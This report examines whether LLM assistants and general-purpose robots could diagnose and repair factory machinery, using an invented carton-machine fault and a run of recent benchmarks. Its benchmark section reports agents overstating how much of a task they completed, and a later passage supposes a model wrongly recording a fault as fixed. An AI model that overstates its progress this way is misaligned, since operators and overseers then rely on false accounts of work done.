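A vibration sensor would never find the cause of the carton machine's stops. In this invented example, suppose whoever moved the light-beam sensor pulled its cable tight over a steel edge. Years of shaking have worn through the insulation and most of the signal wire's strands, so the wire now loses contact for a moment about twice a shift. The mechanic doesn't know this, and the outdated drawing doesn't show the cable's new route.

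Several causes would produce the panel's missing-carton message, so the mechanic starts by working out how they would differ at the moment of a stop. The sensor has a small lamp that lights when a carton breaks the beam, and the PLC has a lamp for each input.

| Possible cause | Carton at the beam in time? | Sensor's lamp | PLC's input lamp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late carton (moved sensor, uneven belt) | No | Lights late | Lights late |
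| Warped cardboard that jams upstream | No | Stays dark | Stays dark |
| Dirty or failing sensor | Yes | Stays dark | Stays dark |
| Break in the signal wire | Yes | Lights | Stays dark |

The last row depends on the control program. On this machine, a carton in the beam switches the PLC's input on. A broken wire leaves the input off, just as a missing carton would. If the sensor instead switched the input off when a carton arrived, as some do, a broken wire would give the same signal as a carton, and the pusher would fire with no carton there. A mechanic who compares the program with the machine's behaviour can rule out causes before picking up a meter.

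The mechanic then splits the system in half. The signal runs from the beam through the sensor, the cable and a row of terminals to the PLC. A test in the middle shows which half contains the fault, and each further test halves what remains. Finding one fault among *n* places this way takes about log₂ *n* tests, so four tests are enough for 16 places, compared with up to 15 if the mechanic tries them one by one.

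Halving works only if the fault is present when the mechanic tests. Here the wire regains contact within a moment, so both lamps look normal during every check. The mechanic could swap a part and wait, but the machine stops only once every four hours on average, so it would have to run for about twelve hours after each swap to show with reasonable confidence whether the swap had fixed the fault. It is quicker to watch several points at once, with one camera at the sensor and another at the PLC recording until the next stop.

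The recording shows a carton reaching the beam in time and the sensor's lamp lighting, while the PLC's lamp stays dark. That leaves the cable, its terminals and the PLC's input. The mechanic locks out the motor and the air supply but keeps the controls powered. The mechanic then places a carton in the beam and follows the cable by hand, bending it gently. The PLC's lamp flickers when the cable is bent at the steel edge.

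The mechanic could have been misled if the damage had been in the wire that powers the sensor. The sensor's lamp would then have gone dark too, making the cable fault look like a bad sensor. The bearing was also failing, so replacing it first would have been reasonable, but the stops would have continued.

### What photocopier technicians tell one another

Technicians also diagnose faults together. Julian Orr, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in California, was studying the company's photocopier technicians by 1984 and published *Talking About Machines* in 1996. According to Books in Progress, he found that technicians solved their most baffling problems by discussion, and that the most instructive part of it was "war stories" about earlier repairs. They often knew many facts about a copier but couldn't fit them together, so they told stories of similar cases until they had a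 coherent account of what was happening inside the machine.

Customers also played a part. *Talking About Machines by Julian Orr* (2008), a review of the book, says Orr saw the job as maintaining a three-way relationship between technicians, customers and machines. A technician needs to know how people use a copier, what they have noticed and what they have already tried.

On the carton machine, such a story might be that someone moved the sensor one summer to get it away from leaking glue. Measurements can't supply that history. An experienced mechanic who hears it would wonder what happened to the cable, and might find the chafed spot in ten minutes without cameras.

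Stories are text, so an LLM can store and retrieve them if somebody tells them. *Factory Operators' Perspectives on Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing* (2024) describes a trial with GPT-3.5 at two factories. The assistant collected operators' reports of problems and used them to answer questions, and eight operators and five managers tried it on recent issues from their own lines. The published evaluation only interviewed people about their views of the assistant, so it can't show whether they found faults faster. Xerox also had many copies of each copier, so a story about one helped with the next, but the story of the carton machine's sensor applies to one machine, and perhaps two people know it.

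### Answering from records

LLMs do best when the answer is already in the data. *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (Zhou and Patel, 2026) describes an agent, an LLM that works in steps and uses software tools, built for the chillers that cool large buildings. A user asks a question in plain language, and the agent writes and runs code to analyse years of work orders and alerts. It is meant to let the plant do this analysis without a data scientist. If the records are good enough, it could find, for example, which chiller has had the most repeat repairs.

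The best-known test of such systems, IBM's *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), gave agents 141 tasks about four chillers and two air-handling units in data centres. The agents could search 2.3 million sensor readings and about 4,200 work orders covering 11 years. An LLM graded the answers against experts' descriptions of a good response. One task was to forecast a chiller's energy use. The right response was to decline, because the power readings were all zero and the chiller had evidently been off.

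GPT-4.1 scored highest, completing 65% of the tasks when it could choose each step after seeing the last result, but only 38% when it had to plan all the steps in advance. The models tested date from early 2025, so newer ones would probably score higher. Agents often overstated how much of a task they had completed, and in around 10% of the failures they should have asked for clarification but didn't. One model's score rose from 59% to 66% after the researchers let the parts of the system ask each other questions.

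The results also varied greatly between kinds of equipment. Agents performed almost perfectly on tasks from a system already in use, but completed only 27% of those about faults in metro trains' air compressors. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) uses a version of the benchmark with 467 tasks and reports that failures are concentrated in tasks that require counting across documents, combining several sources or working out how pieces of equipment relate. Better-organised data might prevent many of these failures.

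Another test from IBM, *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026), covers what a technician should check when a particular alarm goes off. Its 6,690 multiple-choice questions are based on 118 rules that engineers wrote, mostly for building equipment such as air handlers, chillers and boilers. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 73.6%, with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro less than a point behind. Nine practitioners averaged 45% on a sample of 40 questions. The models seem to be ahead of many people in the field on this kind of knowledge, though a practitioner who knows one plant well isn't necessarily familiar with all 16 types of equipment in the test.

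De Silva and colleagues then reversed the conditions, so that "above 80 degrees" became "below 80 degrees", and added "none of the above" as an option. The original answer no longer fitted, but the best model still chose it 63% of the time, apparently because it recognised the general form of the rule without working through the condition. A model could make the same mistake with the carton machine, where the meaning of a dark input lamp depends on whether a carton switches the input on or off. If it assumed the more familiar arrangement, it could give a plausible explanation for the wrong cause.

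### Deciding what to measure next

A mechanic diagnosing a machine has to decide which facts to collect, a step that quizzes skip by supplying the relevant ones. Medical quizzes differ from practice in the same way. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) argues that one-turn quizzes can overstate a model's competence and hide weaknesses such as ordering tests indiscriminately or sticking with an early guess.

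For machines, the closest test uses a simulated espresso maker. McCabe, Lukens and Huang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?*, gave it nine possible faults, eight sensors and four actions, such as refilling the tank or running a descaling cycle. An LLM first received all the sensor readings. On each turn, up to a limit of ten, it then had to name a fault and choose one action and one sensor to read next. Guessing at random without repeats would take five turns on average.

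Of the 12 models McCabe and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right most often on its first attempt, in 61% of cases. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the most efficient, averaging 1.7 turns. The newer Claude 5 Sonnet averaged 2.3, so greater general ability didn't always make diagnosis more efficient. Two small open models did worse than guessing by elimination, partly because they lost track of what they had already ruled out. These models improved significantly when the researchers listed the remaining options for them.

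The best models can evidently refine a diagnosis as evidence comes in. But the espresso maker is easy to diagnose, because the possible faults are known and few, the sensors work, the fault never disappears, and the simulation confirms a correct guess at once. On the carton machine, confirming a diagnosis takes twelve hours, and no list of faults would include "somebody pulled the cable over a steel edge". The test did not include the largest models of late 2026, which may do better.

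A plant could instead have a specialised program read the sensors and an LLM combine the program's diagnosis with everything else. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) tested this with seven recent LLMs, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 150 runs of a simulated chemical plant. The LLMs identified the fault in 64.7% of cases on their own and in 77.4% when given the program's diagnosis. The program was more accurate without the LLMs, at 83.3%.

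Combining the LLMs with the program could have helped, since a perfect judge of which one to believe would have been right 92.8% of the time. The LLMs mostly erred by sticking to their own answer. In 295 cases where they were wrong and the program was right, they did not accept the program's correction 140 times. In 99 cases where they were right and the program was wrong, they accepted its error only 15 times.

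Kim recommends comparing any such combination with its stronger part, which is sensible for a plant that already has a good specialist program. But Kim's program was trained on earlier runs of the same six faults. No such program exists for the carton machine, and nobody has the data to train one. An LLM that is right two times in three might be the best software available for that machine, if it did as well there as in a simulation.

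### An AI model that diagnoses and an operator who measures

The simplest way to use an LLM for diagnosis is to have an operator at the machine describe the stops, send photographs and carry out the model's suggested checks one at a time. Much of the carton machine's diagnosis could be done this way. An operator can set up two phones to film the lamps, and can upload the drawing and the PLC program if the plant has them. The model can work out what each pattern of lamps would mean.

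Published trials of assistants for factory staff give little idea of how well an unskilled person could find a fault with an AI model's help. In *Intelligent Manufacturing Support* (2025), three people at Oak Ridge National Laboratory rated an assistant's answers to six questions about equipment, based on the manuals. BCG reports that jobs took 15–20% less time at a renewable-energy company whose field teams used BCG's assistant for troubleshooting, planning the order of work and looking up service history. However, BCG sells the assistant, and the users were already technicians. Neither source compares an unskilled person using an AI model with a mechanic working on the same broken machine.

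The arrangement can fail in several ways, and one is a wrong reading, which sends the search into the wrong half of the machine. If each of four halving tests is right 95% of the time, all four are right in 81% of searches. At 90% per test, all four are right in only 66%. Beginners make such errors easily, for example by touching a meter's probe to the neighbouring terminal, and a model may not catch them. In all five of Kim's datasets, a false outside diagnosis caused LLMs to abandon some correct answers. Asking for a photograph of every measurement would help, because the model could then check where the probe was.

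Details the operator leaves out may matter more. A mechanic who kneels to check the sensor's lamp may also notice a shiny rub mark on the cable. An operator who is asked about the lamp may report that it is on and miss the cause of the fault. Video would capture some of these details, but not the roughness a mechanic feels when turning a worn bearing by hand.

A model that relies on the outdated drawing will send the operator to the sensor's old position. The operator's reply that there is no sensor there would be a valuable clue if the model responds with a question about what is there, rather than repeating the instruction. When the machine runs well for an hour after someone has cleaned the sensor, a model that tends to overstate its success might record the fault as fixed.

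Safety sets a firmer limit. An operator can safely film a lamp from outside the guard, but bending the cable means reaching into the machine with its controls live and its motor and air supply locked out. The plant must either train operators in lockout, which means they need some skill, or limit the AI-guided checks to those done from outside the guard and call a mechanic for the rest.

That division of labour requires a way to tell when a fault is beyond the model's ability. McCabe and colleagues found a usable warning sign by putting the same opening question to a model repeatedly and measuring how much its answers varied. When the answers varied a lot, the models needed 4.9 turns on average to find the fault, about as many as guessing by elimination, compared with 2.5 when the answers agreed. A plant could bring in a mechanic, on site or by video, when the answers disagree. This check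 wouldn't catch a model that is consistently wrong, as many were when De Silva and colleagues reversed the rules.

With these precautions, an operator and an AI model could probably trace the stops to the stretch between the sensor and the PLC. A mechanic would then need perhaps half an hour to find the damaged spot. A new sensor cable is cheap and often plugs in at the sensor's end. The failing bearing, however, still has to come off the shaft after it has been diagnosed.

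## Doing the repair: what general-purpose robots can manage

After the carton machine's random stops are traced to a damaged sensor cable, someone still has to replace the cable and remove the failing gearbox bearing. A general-purpose robot can do many different tasks, unlike a machine built for one maintenance job. To take the mechanic's place here, it would have to do both repairs on a machine it had never worked on.

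### What the two repairs demand

The cable is the easier job. The robot reaches behind the guard, finds the plug at the back of the sensor partly by touch, unscrews its locking ring and pulls the plug out. It cuts the ties holding the old cable, lays a new one along a route that clears the steel edge, and connects the other end to the terminals beside the PLC. Cables bend and sag, which makes them awkward for robots because pushing one end doesn't move the other predictably. The robot has to keep watching the cable and correcting its movements.

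Replacing the bearing takes longer and needs far more force. The robot removes the guard and the chain, cuts away the welded bracket, and undoes the rusted bolts on the housing. It draws the bearing off the shaft with a puller, a clamp that pulls very hard as its screw is turned. Then it cleans the shaft, fits the new bearing, closes the housing and realigns the motor.

Suppose the plug's ring needs half a newton-metre of torque and a housing bolt needs 80, or 160 times as much. The same robot must control both. Applying 80 newton-metres with a 40-centimetre wrench takes a force of 200 newtons at the end of the wrench, about the weight of 20 kilograms. Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot Atlas can handle 30 kilograms continuously and 50 for a moment, according to Rezika, so control is probably a bigger obstacle than strength. The robot has to brace itself so that the wrench doesn't push it backwards,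 and when a rusted bolt suddenly gives way, it has to stop its arm before the wrench hits something.

A mechanic also knows by feel whether a stuck bolt is loosening or about to break. As a bolt comes loose, the resistance peaks and then drops, but when a bolt is starting to tear, the head keeps turning while the resistance stays high. A robot with a good torque sensor could in principle tell these apart, though it would need practice on bolts that actually break.

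The last two demands are noticing problems nobody asked about and recovering from mistakes. A mechanic who saw metal flakes in the gearbox oil would know that a gear is damaged as well. If a bolt snaps, the robot has to drill it out instead of unscrewing it, which requires a new plan and different tools.

### From camera images to movement

A robot foundation model is a model trained on large amounts of varied data that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. The most common design is a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, introduced, is one of them. Such a model typically works in a loop:

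1. The model receives the current camera images, an instruction such as "unplug the sensor cable", and usually the positions of the robot's joints.
2. A network that has already learned from images and text converts these into numbers that represent the objects in view and the goal.
3. Another part of the model converts those numbers into movements, often as a "chunk", a short sequence of positions for the arms and grippers.
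4. The robot carries out the chunk, the cameras take new images, and the loop starts again.

There are several ways to do the third step, and *SELF-VLA* (2026), a paper on robotic disassembly, compares some of them. The model OpenVLA divides movements into discrete units and predicts them one step at a time, much as a language model predicts words. π0.5, from the US company Physical Intelligence, uses flow matching. In training, the software takes a chunk *A* that a person demonstrated and mixes it with random noise *ε*:

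*A*_τ = τ*A* + (1 − τ)*ε*

Here τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the demonstrated movement). The network learns to predict the direction from the noise to the demonstration, *A* − *ε*. To produce a movement, it starts from noise and takes several small steps in the predicted direction.

Flow matching helps when there are several right answers. If half the demonstrators route the cable to the left of a bracket and half to the right, a network that learned the average of their movements would steer into the bracket. Flow matching can instead produce a path on one side.

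Chunks make movement smoother, but the model doesn't take in new images while the robot carries one out. If a bolt begins to tear in the middle of a chunk, a faster controller with a force limit has to intervene.

For longer jobs, developers often add a second model. In DeepMind's system, a reasoning model called Gemini Robotics ER 2 plans the steps, uses the VLA to carry them out and tracks progress. Parada says it can manage tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. Those tasks are still much shorter than a bearing replacement, which takes hours.

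### Fine-tuning and transfer

Robots learn most of these skills from demonstrations. Benjie Holson, who devised the Robot Olympics, a set of difficult household challenges, explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it in months* that a person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times and developers train a model on the recordings.

Fine-tuning means training an existing foundation model further on examples of a particular task. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to collect demonstrations, train the model, test it on the robot, and use the failures to choose which demonstrations to collect next. The robot maker Almond did this for four days, after which its two-armed robot could deburr spacers (remove the rough edges left on the parts). Four days is quick, and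 deburring is real workshop work, but Physical Intelligence doesn't give a success rate.

The same approach makes little sense for the carton machine. DeepMind typically needs up to 200 examples to adapt its smaller model to a new two-armed robot. If the gearbox job also took 200 demonstrations, each lasting half an hour for the central steps alone, somebody would spend 100 hours teaching the robot. A mechanic could do the repair many times in those 100 hours, and it comes up only once every six years.

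A repair robot therefore depends on transfer, the ability to do a learned task with new objects or in a new place without retraining. Physical Intelligence's model π0.7 has shown a related ability, doing a learned task with different robot arms. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026), the model folded clothes with two industrial arms after learning to fold only on much smaller, hobby-grade hardware. It had used the industrial arms before only for other tasks.

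That is impressive, because the larger arms have to move differently to get the same result. It would help a plant whose repair robot differs from the one in the training data. But repairing the carton machine requires a robot to handle unfamiliar objects in unknown condition, and success at folding on new arms is weak evidence of how a robot would handle a rusted housing.

### Epoch AI's ratings and what has changed since

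*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a February review by the research group Epoch AI, rates robots' abilities task by task on a five-level scale. At "early research stage", robots have shown only fragments of a task. At "significant limits in lab", they have shown individual skills under severe constraints. At "validated in lab", they do most of the task reasonably reliably in controlled conditions. The top two levels are "pilot deployment", for real use on a limited scale, and "production deployment", for commercial use with proven economic value.

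Three of the tasks resemble parts of a repair:

| Task | Rating | Best results | Main gaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Connecting cables inside a PC case | Significant limits in lab | 100% success with four rigid connectors, at 27 seconds each | No attempt inside a cramped case |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research stage | A robot positioned planks of one type for a shelf | A person did all the screwing |
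| Inserting small objects precisely | Significant limits in lab | Laces through eyelets: 83% success, about five times slower than a person | No transfer to new objects |

The battery maker CATL claims a better result with cables, saying that its humanoid robots insert connectors on flexible cables into battery packs with 99% reliability at human speed. Those robots do the same job on the same product all day and can easily reach the connector, whereas a robot repairing the carton machine would do varied work behind the guard, where parts are harder to reach.

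Physical Intelligence's robot unlocked a door and a lockbox with a key, about five times slower than a person. The company's average success rate across its Robot Olympics tasks was about 52%, and it had collected under nine hours of training data for most of them. Rivière and Denain found no evidence that the robot could open other locks. They consider such transfer the main bottleneck and speed a lesser one, since a slow robot can work 20 hours a day. But speed matters more in a breakdown than in a warehouse, because the whole production line may be waiting for the repair.

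Some results have improved since February. In DeepMind's July tests of Gemini Robotics 2, two arms with simple grippers succeeded in 89.6% of precise insertions and 78.9% of tasks that involved gathering sets of tools, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. The figures are DeepMind's own, and the insertions differed from those in Epoch AI's review, so the numbers don't measure progress directly.

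The same tests show that posture matters. A humanoid succeeded in picking things up 76.3% of the time from a shelf and 68.4% from a table, but only 45.7% from the floor, where mechanics often have to work. Rezika mentions a detachable robotic hand as one possible answer to poor access. It can grasp from several directions in spaces too tight for an ordinary arm, and its developers suggest using it to inspect machinery and retrieve objects from inside.

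DeepMind followed up in November with Gemini Robotics 2.5. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in more than 200 real-world tasks, the system's success rates were 30% to 100% higher than an earlier baseline, and it worked 20% to 30% faster. At two Mercedes-Benz plants, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and sorted them into the order the production line needed, with 96% success. DeepMind hasn't published the number of trials or how long each one took.

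### Taking things apart and putting them back together

In the closest published test to a repair, Das, Neilan and Koskinopoulou of Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh had two robot arms take apart a hard disk drive, a small PC and a laptop (*UNMAKE*, 2026). One arm held the device and lifted parts out. The other had an electric screwdriver with a camera, a force sensor and small jaws to catch the screw.

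An LLM, GPT-5.1, directed the arms by choosing among three programmed skills: unscrewing, lifting out a part and turning the device over. Nobody told it what the device was or in what order to remove the parts. After every action, separate vision software checked whether the screw or part had come out, and the LLM used the result to choose the next action.

For comparison, the researchers ran the same arms through a fixed sequence based on service manuals. Both systems could try each step up to three times. On average, the fixed sequence completed 58.1% of the steps. The LLM-directed system completed 89.7% but took 22% longer. Most of the fixed sequence's failures resulted from earlier ones. For example, if a screw stayed in, the robot still tried to lift the lid.

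Full disassembly was less common. The LLM-directed system completed it in six of ten runs on the hard drive, two of ten on the PC and none of ten on the laptop. Under the strict scoring, a run that started with a part already missing couldn't count as complete, which explains some of the unfinished runs on the hard drive and the PC. The researchers didn't remove any parts from the laptop beforehand, so the rule doesn't account for its results.

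In ten more runs, the robot completed 90.9% of the steps on a hard drive from another maker, which was not in the main camera system's training data. This is modest evidence of transfer to other drives. Epoch AI's furniture rating also now looks somewhat dated, because a robot has used a tool in a long task without a prescribed sequence.

The carton machine would be much harder. Das and colleagues list seized fasteners and earlier modifications among the main difficulties of disassembly, but they tested ordinary office electronics with tiny screws. The robot also didn't have to put anything back together, which recycling doesn't require but repair does.

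Reassembly may be harder for robots than disassembly. In DeepMind's July tests, a humanoid with five-fingered hands unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but managed to screw one in only 36% of the time. The robot can unscrew a bulb by turning it until it comes free, but to screw one in, it must first line up the threads, and a small tilt can jam them. A slight tilt can also cause damage in machine repair, where a misaligned bearing can harm the shaft as it goes on. If Gemini Robotics 2.5 doubled the 36% success rate, the best case in DeepMind's reported range, the robot would still fail to screw in the bulb more than one time in four.

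### How errors build up over a repair

A robot can have a high success rate on each step and still fail at many whole repairs. If a job has *n* independent steps and each succeeds with probability *p*, they all succeed with probability *pⁿ*. For a 20-step job, that is 36% if each step succeeds 95% of the time, and 82% if each succeeds 99% of the time. To finish 95% of such jobs without any retries, a robot would need a success rate of about 99.7% on every step.

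The laptop runs fit this pattern. The robot completed 81.7% of the 12 steps on average. If the steps were independent, it would finish about 9% of runs, so finishing none of the ten is unsurprising.

Retries can change the result a lot. Suppose the robot notices a failed step with probability *d* and its second attempt succeeds with probability *q*. The chance of completing the step rises to *p* + (1 − *p*)*dq*. With *p* at 95%, a 20-step job looks like this:

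| Retries | Failures noticed | Second attempt succeeds | Success per step | All 20 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 95% | 36% |
| One | All | 95% | 99.75% | 95% |
| One | Four in five | 95% | 98.8% | 79% |
| One | All | 50% | 97.5% | 60% |

Allowing a robot one retry, with perfect error detection, helps more than raising the success rate of every step from 95% to 99%. This favours repair robots, because a repair usually allows a second attempt and a production line often doesn't. O'Shei (2026), in *Skill count hides the reliability gap in robotics*, argues that factories need thousands of consecutive cycles without an error, and that the number of skills a robot has matters much less. He is probably right about production, where a robot that sorts brackets with 96% success drops or misplaces one in 25. But a mechanic replaces the gearbox bearing only once in six years.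 A robot doing that repair can fumble with the plug five times, as long as it does no damage and can detect when it has finished. It also needs a wide range of skills.

But the table's assumptions are optimistic in two ways. First, it assumes the robot can detect its own errors. In the Edinburgh experiment, the software that checked screws classified 16 of 18 test images correctly. With so few images, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 65% to 99%. It also distinguished only three states (screwdriver in place, screwdriver out of place and screw gone), so it wouldn't detect flakes in the oil.

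General-purpose models may become better at judging a robot's planned movements. When Anthropic had language models supervise a vision-language-action (VLA) model, newer language models were better at recognising when a proposed movement would fail. Even with the best supervisors, the combination did slightly worse than the VLA alone on tasks the VLA could already do. But the strongest language models helped on tasks the VLA couldn't do by itself, which is the more relevant result for an unfamiliar repair.

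The other generous assumption is that a second attempt has a good chance of succeeding. That is true if a plug slipped from the gripper, but if a bolt has rusted in place, the same movement will fail again and the robot has to switch to oil or heat. The Edinburgh system, which chose its next action based on what the cameras showed, recovered from 31 of 40 failed attempts. The fixed sequence, which only repeated itself, recovered from 5 of 124, though some of the 124 were attempts to remove parts that weren't there.

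Some errors can't be undone. If a housing has six rusted bolts and each has a 3% chance of snapping, there is a 17% chance at least one will. Better error detection would help the robot recognize a broken bolt, but the robot would still need to be able to drill it out.

### How fast dexterity is improving

The case for fast progress rests partly on recent benchmark results. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from Playground, a company that ranks robot-control models and offers to evaluate them, reports that two general-purpose LLMs that control robots by writing code now lead its index, ahead of all models designed for robots. The odds that the best system outscores π0, the leader in October 2024, doubled about every five months for two years and have doubled about every five weeks since September. On precision tasks, progress was flat for a year, and then the best system's odds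 rose 21-fold in three months.

Success rates on hard tasks are still low. On RoboDojo-RC, a test with real robots, the top LLM finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks. Including failed attempts, each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115, so a single attempt takes about three minutes and costs about $12. Playground calculates that if the pace since September continues for a year, the best system will finish nine in ten of these tasks. At the slower two-year pace, it would finish about a quarter.

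The two forecasts differ widely, and the faster one is weakly supported. It extrapolates a year ahead from 12 weeks of data, and much of the rise in those weeks came from two models released eight days apart, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Together they added 281 points to the index, equivalent to a fivefold rise in the odds. Two more such releases are quite possible, but these two are too few to establish a rate. Dedicated robot models are still improving at the slower pace.

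The reason the LLMs improved also matters. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quotes Anthropic as saying that its models' earlier gains in robotics came from "much more general scaling" and not from a concerted effort. If so, robots should keep improving as long as LLMs do. Playground instead attributes the latest jump to labs now training their models specifically for robots, because the two leaders do much better than their coding ability predicts. Such training can also produce rapid progress, but the gains may carry over less well to tasks outside the training data, such as removing an old bearing.

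Clark's newsletter also reports that the robot start-up Sunday believes the best way to get transfer is to combine a larger pretrained model with a small amount of high-quality data. If that is true, a plant would benefit greatly, because it could only ever supply a small amount of data for one old machine.

Holson's experience supports the optimists too. He designed his challenges to require abilities that robots lacked, and expected that turning a key or spreading peanut butter would need a sense of force. Physical Intelligence's robots did both with cameras alone. Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what such robots could do. Still, even after training for specific tasks, their success rate across the challenges averaged only about half, which is far too low for a repair.

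In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Schaal (2025), of the London School of Economics, gives theoretical reasons to expect slower progress. The paper starts from Moravec's paradox, the observation that many things people find easy are hard for machines, and vice versa. One explanation is that evolution had far longer to refine movement and touch than mathematics. Schaal adds that physical tasks often depend on tacit knowledge and have little digital training data, and that the brain's structure may suit movement better than that of artificial networks.

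The evolutionary argument is hard to apply to repair. Schaal treats small differences between people as a sign that evolution has optimised a skill. People vary little in how well they pick up a cup but widely in how well they get a seized bearing off a shaft, which takes years to learn. By that measure, the mechanic's special skill should be easier to automate than the ordinary grip and touch it depends on. The argument also can't be used to predict when machines will catch up, and progress can resume abruptly after a long plateau, as the recent jump in precision tasks shows.

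The shortage of data is a better reason for caution. Developers can film thousands of people folding shirts, but few have reason to record a robot freeing rusted bolts, and each attempt changes or destroys the bolt. Simulation could help if it reproduced rust and wear accurately, and video-generation models might eventually help too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that some of these models are beginning to learn how the physical world works, but describes the move from video into physical spaces as being at an early stage.

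Robots also still do poorly on long tasks in simulated tests. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports the AI Index's finding that robots fail about 88% of household tasks in BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulation of long household chores. That figure predates the autumn's new models, so robots can probably do better now. But in December the best system on another simulated benchmark, RoboDojo-Sim, had an average success rate of only 36%, according to 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026). That system, a dedicated robot model from the Chinese company Manifold AI, scored higher than OpenAI's entry, so LLMs don't lead on every benchmark.

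Rankings also have flaws. itcanthink points out in *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* that tests on real robots are expensive, partly because somebody has to reset the scene after each attempt. The post also describes an attempt to game RoboArena, a ranking in which volunteers compare pairs of models. Some teams volunteered as evaluators but often didn't complete their assigned comparisons.

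On balance, the optimists have the better evidence for light tasks in plain view, where robots have improved faster than even Holson expected. It seems plausible that within a few years a robot will be able to replace the sensor cable on an unfamiliar machine, at least if the cable is easy to reach. There is much less evidence that a robot could replace the bearing. Rezika considers dealing with corrosion, damaged threads and undocumented modifications one of the largest remaining gaps between robots and technicians, and none of these benchmark results shows whether it is closing. A more useful test would be to have robots change the bearings in a dozen worn gearboxes they had never handled, and then run the gearboxes for a month.

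## Where robots already do maintenance

Robots inspect machinery in ordinary factories, and in a few industries they also repair equipment. Unlike the general-purpose robots in laboratories, each repair robot does one kind of job, such as sealing joints in gas pipes, and a person usually steers it.

### Inspection rounds

At AB InBev's brewery in Leuven, Belgium, the four-legged robot Spot walks past ten packaging lines and makes 1,800 inspections a week. It checks the temperature of bearings, motors and gearboxes and listens for air leaks. Boston Dynamics, which makes Spot, reports that the robot found nearly 150 anomalies in the first six months, after a test in 2022. At 1,800 inspections a week, that is about one anomaly per 300 inspections. The figure doesn't show how many anomalies were real faults, or how many faults the robot missed.

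Other food companies have followed. At Cargill's oilseed plant in Amsterdam, Spot makes about 10,000 autonomous inspections a week, according to Food Engineering's *Cargill Deploys Boston Dynamics’ Robot Dog at Amsterdam Facility* (2025). That is about one a minute around the clock, so each inspection must be a quick reading rather than a mechanic's examination. Coca-Cola Europacific Partners uses Spot at two British plants to monitor almost 600 points on seven production lines, Manufacturing Outlook reports. Data centre operators also want such robots, partly for security patrols, according to Fortune (2026).

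Robots can make inspection rounds for weeks without a person in control. Software from the Oxford Robotics Institute steered a Spot robot around the Joint European Torus (JET), a fusion experiment near Oxford, for 35 days, according to World Nuclear News' *Autonomous robot completes 35-day trial inspecting JET*. Rivière and Denain also list underwater vehicles that film pipes and a drone that inspects the insides of boilers. They explain that robots became good at moving around before they became good at handling objects because moving around requires less precision. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it grasps a glass.

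Drones already inspect wind turbines, though some still need a pilot. The French energy company ENGIE tested a drone that flies inside turbine blades and cut the inspection time from about 30 minutes to 20, but the result depended heavily on the pilot's skill. Another drone connects a cable to the tip of a blade's lightning conductor and measures its electrical resistance. It can test eight or more turbines a day, compared with about two for technicians on ropes. The technicians now re-check only the suspect blades.

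Inspection robots suit old machinery because they carry their own sensors. A robot with a thermal camera might detect the carton machine's gearbox getting warmer from month to month, though it would probably miss the intermittent fault in the sensor cable. A mechanic would still have to do both repairs. Boston Dynamics says AB InBev's main aim was to give its maintenance team more "wrench time", meaning more hours on repairs and fewer looking for problems.

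### Repairing wind-turbine blades

Rain slowly wears away the front edge of wind-turbine blades. Technicians usually repair them by hand, hanging from ropes or standing on a suspended platform. The Latvian company Aerones instead winches a robot up to the blade. The robot steadies itself with jointed arms and switches tools to grind off the damage, clean the surface, apply and sand filler, and add a protective coating.

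ENGIE's *Innovation in wind power* describes a trial of a blade-repair robot on a turbine with 55-metre blades at Bétheniville in France. The robot repaired the worst 10 to 15 metres in 30 to 35 hours, at an estimated cost of €13,000 per turbine. A person operated it manually throughout. ENGIE considers it unsuitable for very severe erosion, where somebody has to rebuild the blade's shape.

A larger job followed at Dainville, also in France, where Aerones repaired 36 blades on 12 turbines of the same model. Each blade took an average of 4 hours 40 minutes, according to Aerones' *Vestas France & TotalEnergies* (2026). Installing and removing the robot took two and a half hours, more than half of that time. The crew finished about 1.3 blades a day. At the planned ten hours a day, that is nearly eight hours per blade, so the average evidently leaves out about three hours of other delays per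 blade.

The robot is faster in two comparisons with conventional blade repair, but the implied time savings are very different. Aerones, which sells the service, uses an industry benchmark of one blade a day and reports that its repairs are over 30% faster than traditional methods. ENGIE estimates that conventional repair of a single 55-metre blade takes five to nine days, depending on the method and the wind.

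Besides working faster, the robot reduces the need for rope work. A safety coordinator at TotalEnergies, the client at Dainville, says French labour law requires companies to limit such work and to use an alternative as soon as one exists. The robot also keeps technicians away from the chemicals. The Aerones crew still has to lock out the turbine, which Vestas, the turbine's maker, trained them to do.

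A Japanese robot from LEBO Robotics works similarly, with an operator steering it from the ground. According to the Government of Japan (2025), it halves polishing time and cuts painting time by two-thirds compared with manual work. In August 2025, LEBO expected to offer fully autonomous robots within a few years.

### Sealing gas mains from the inside

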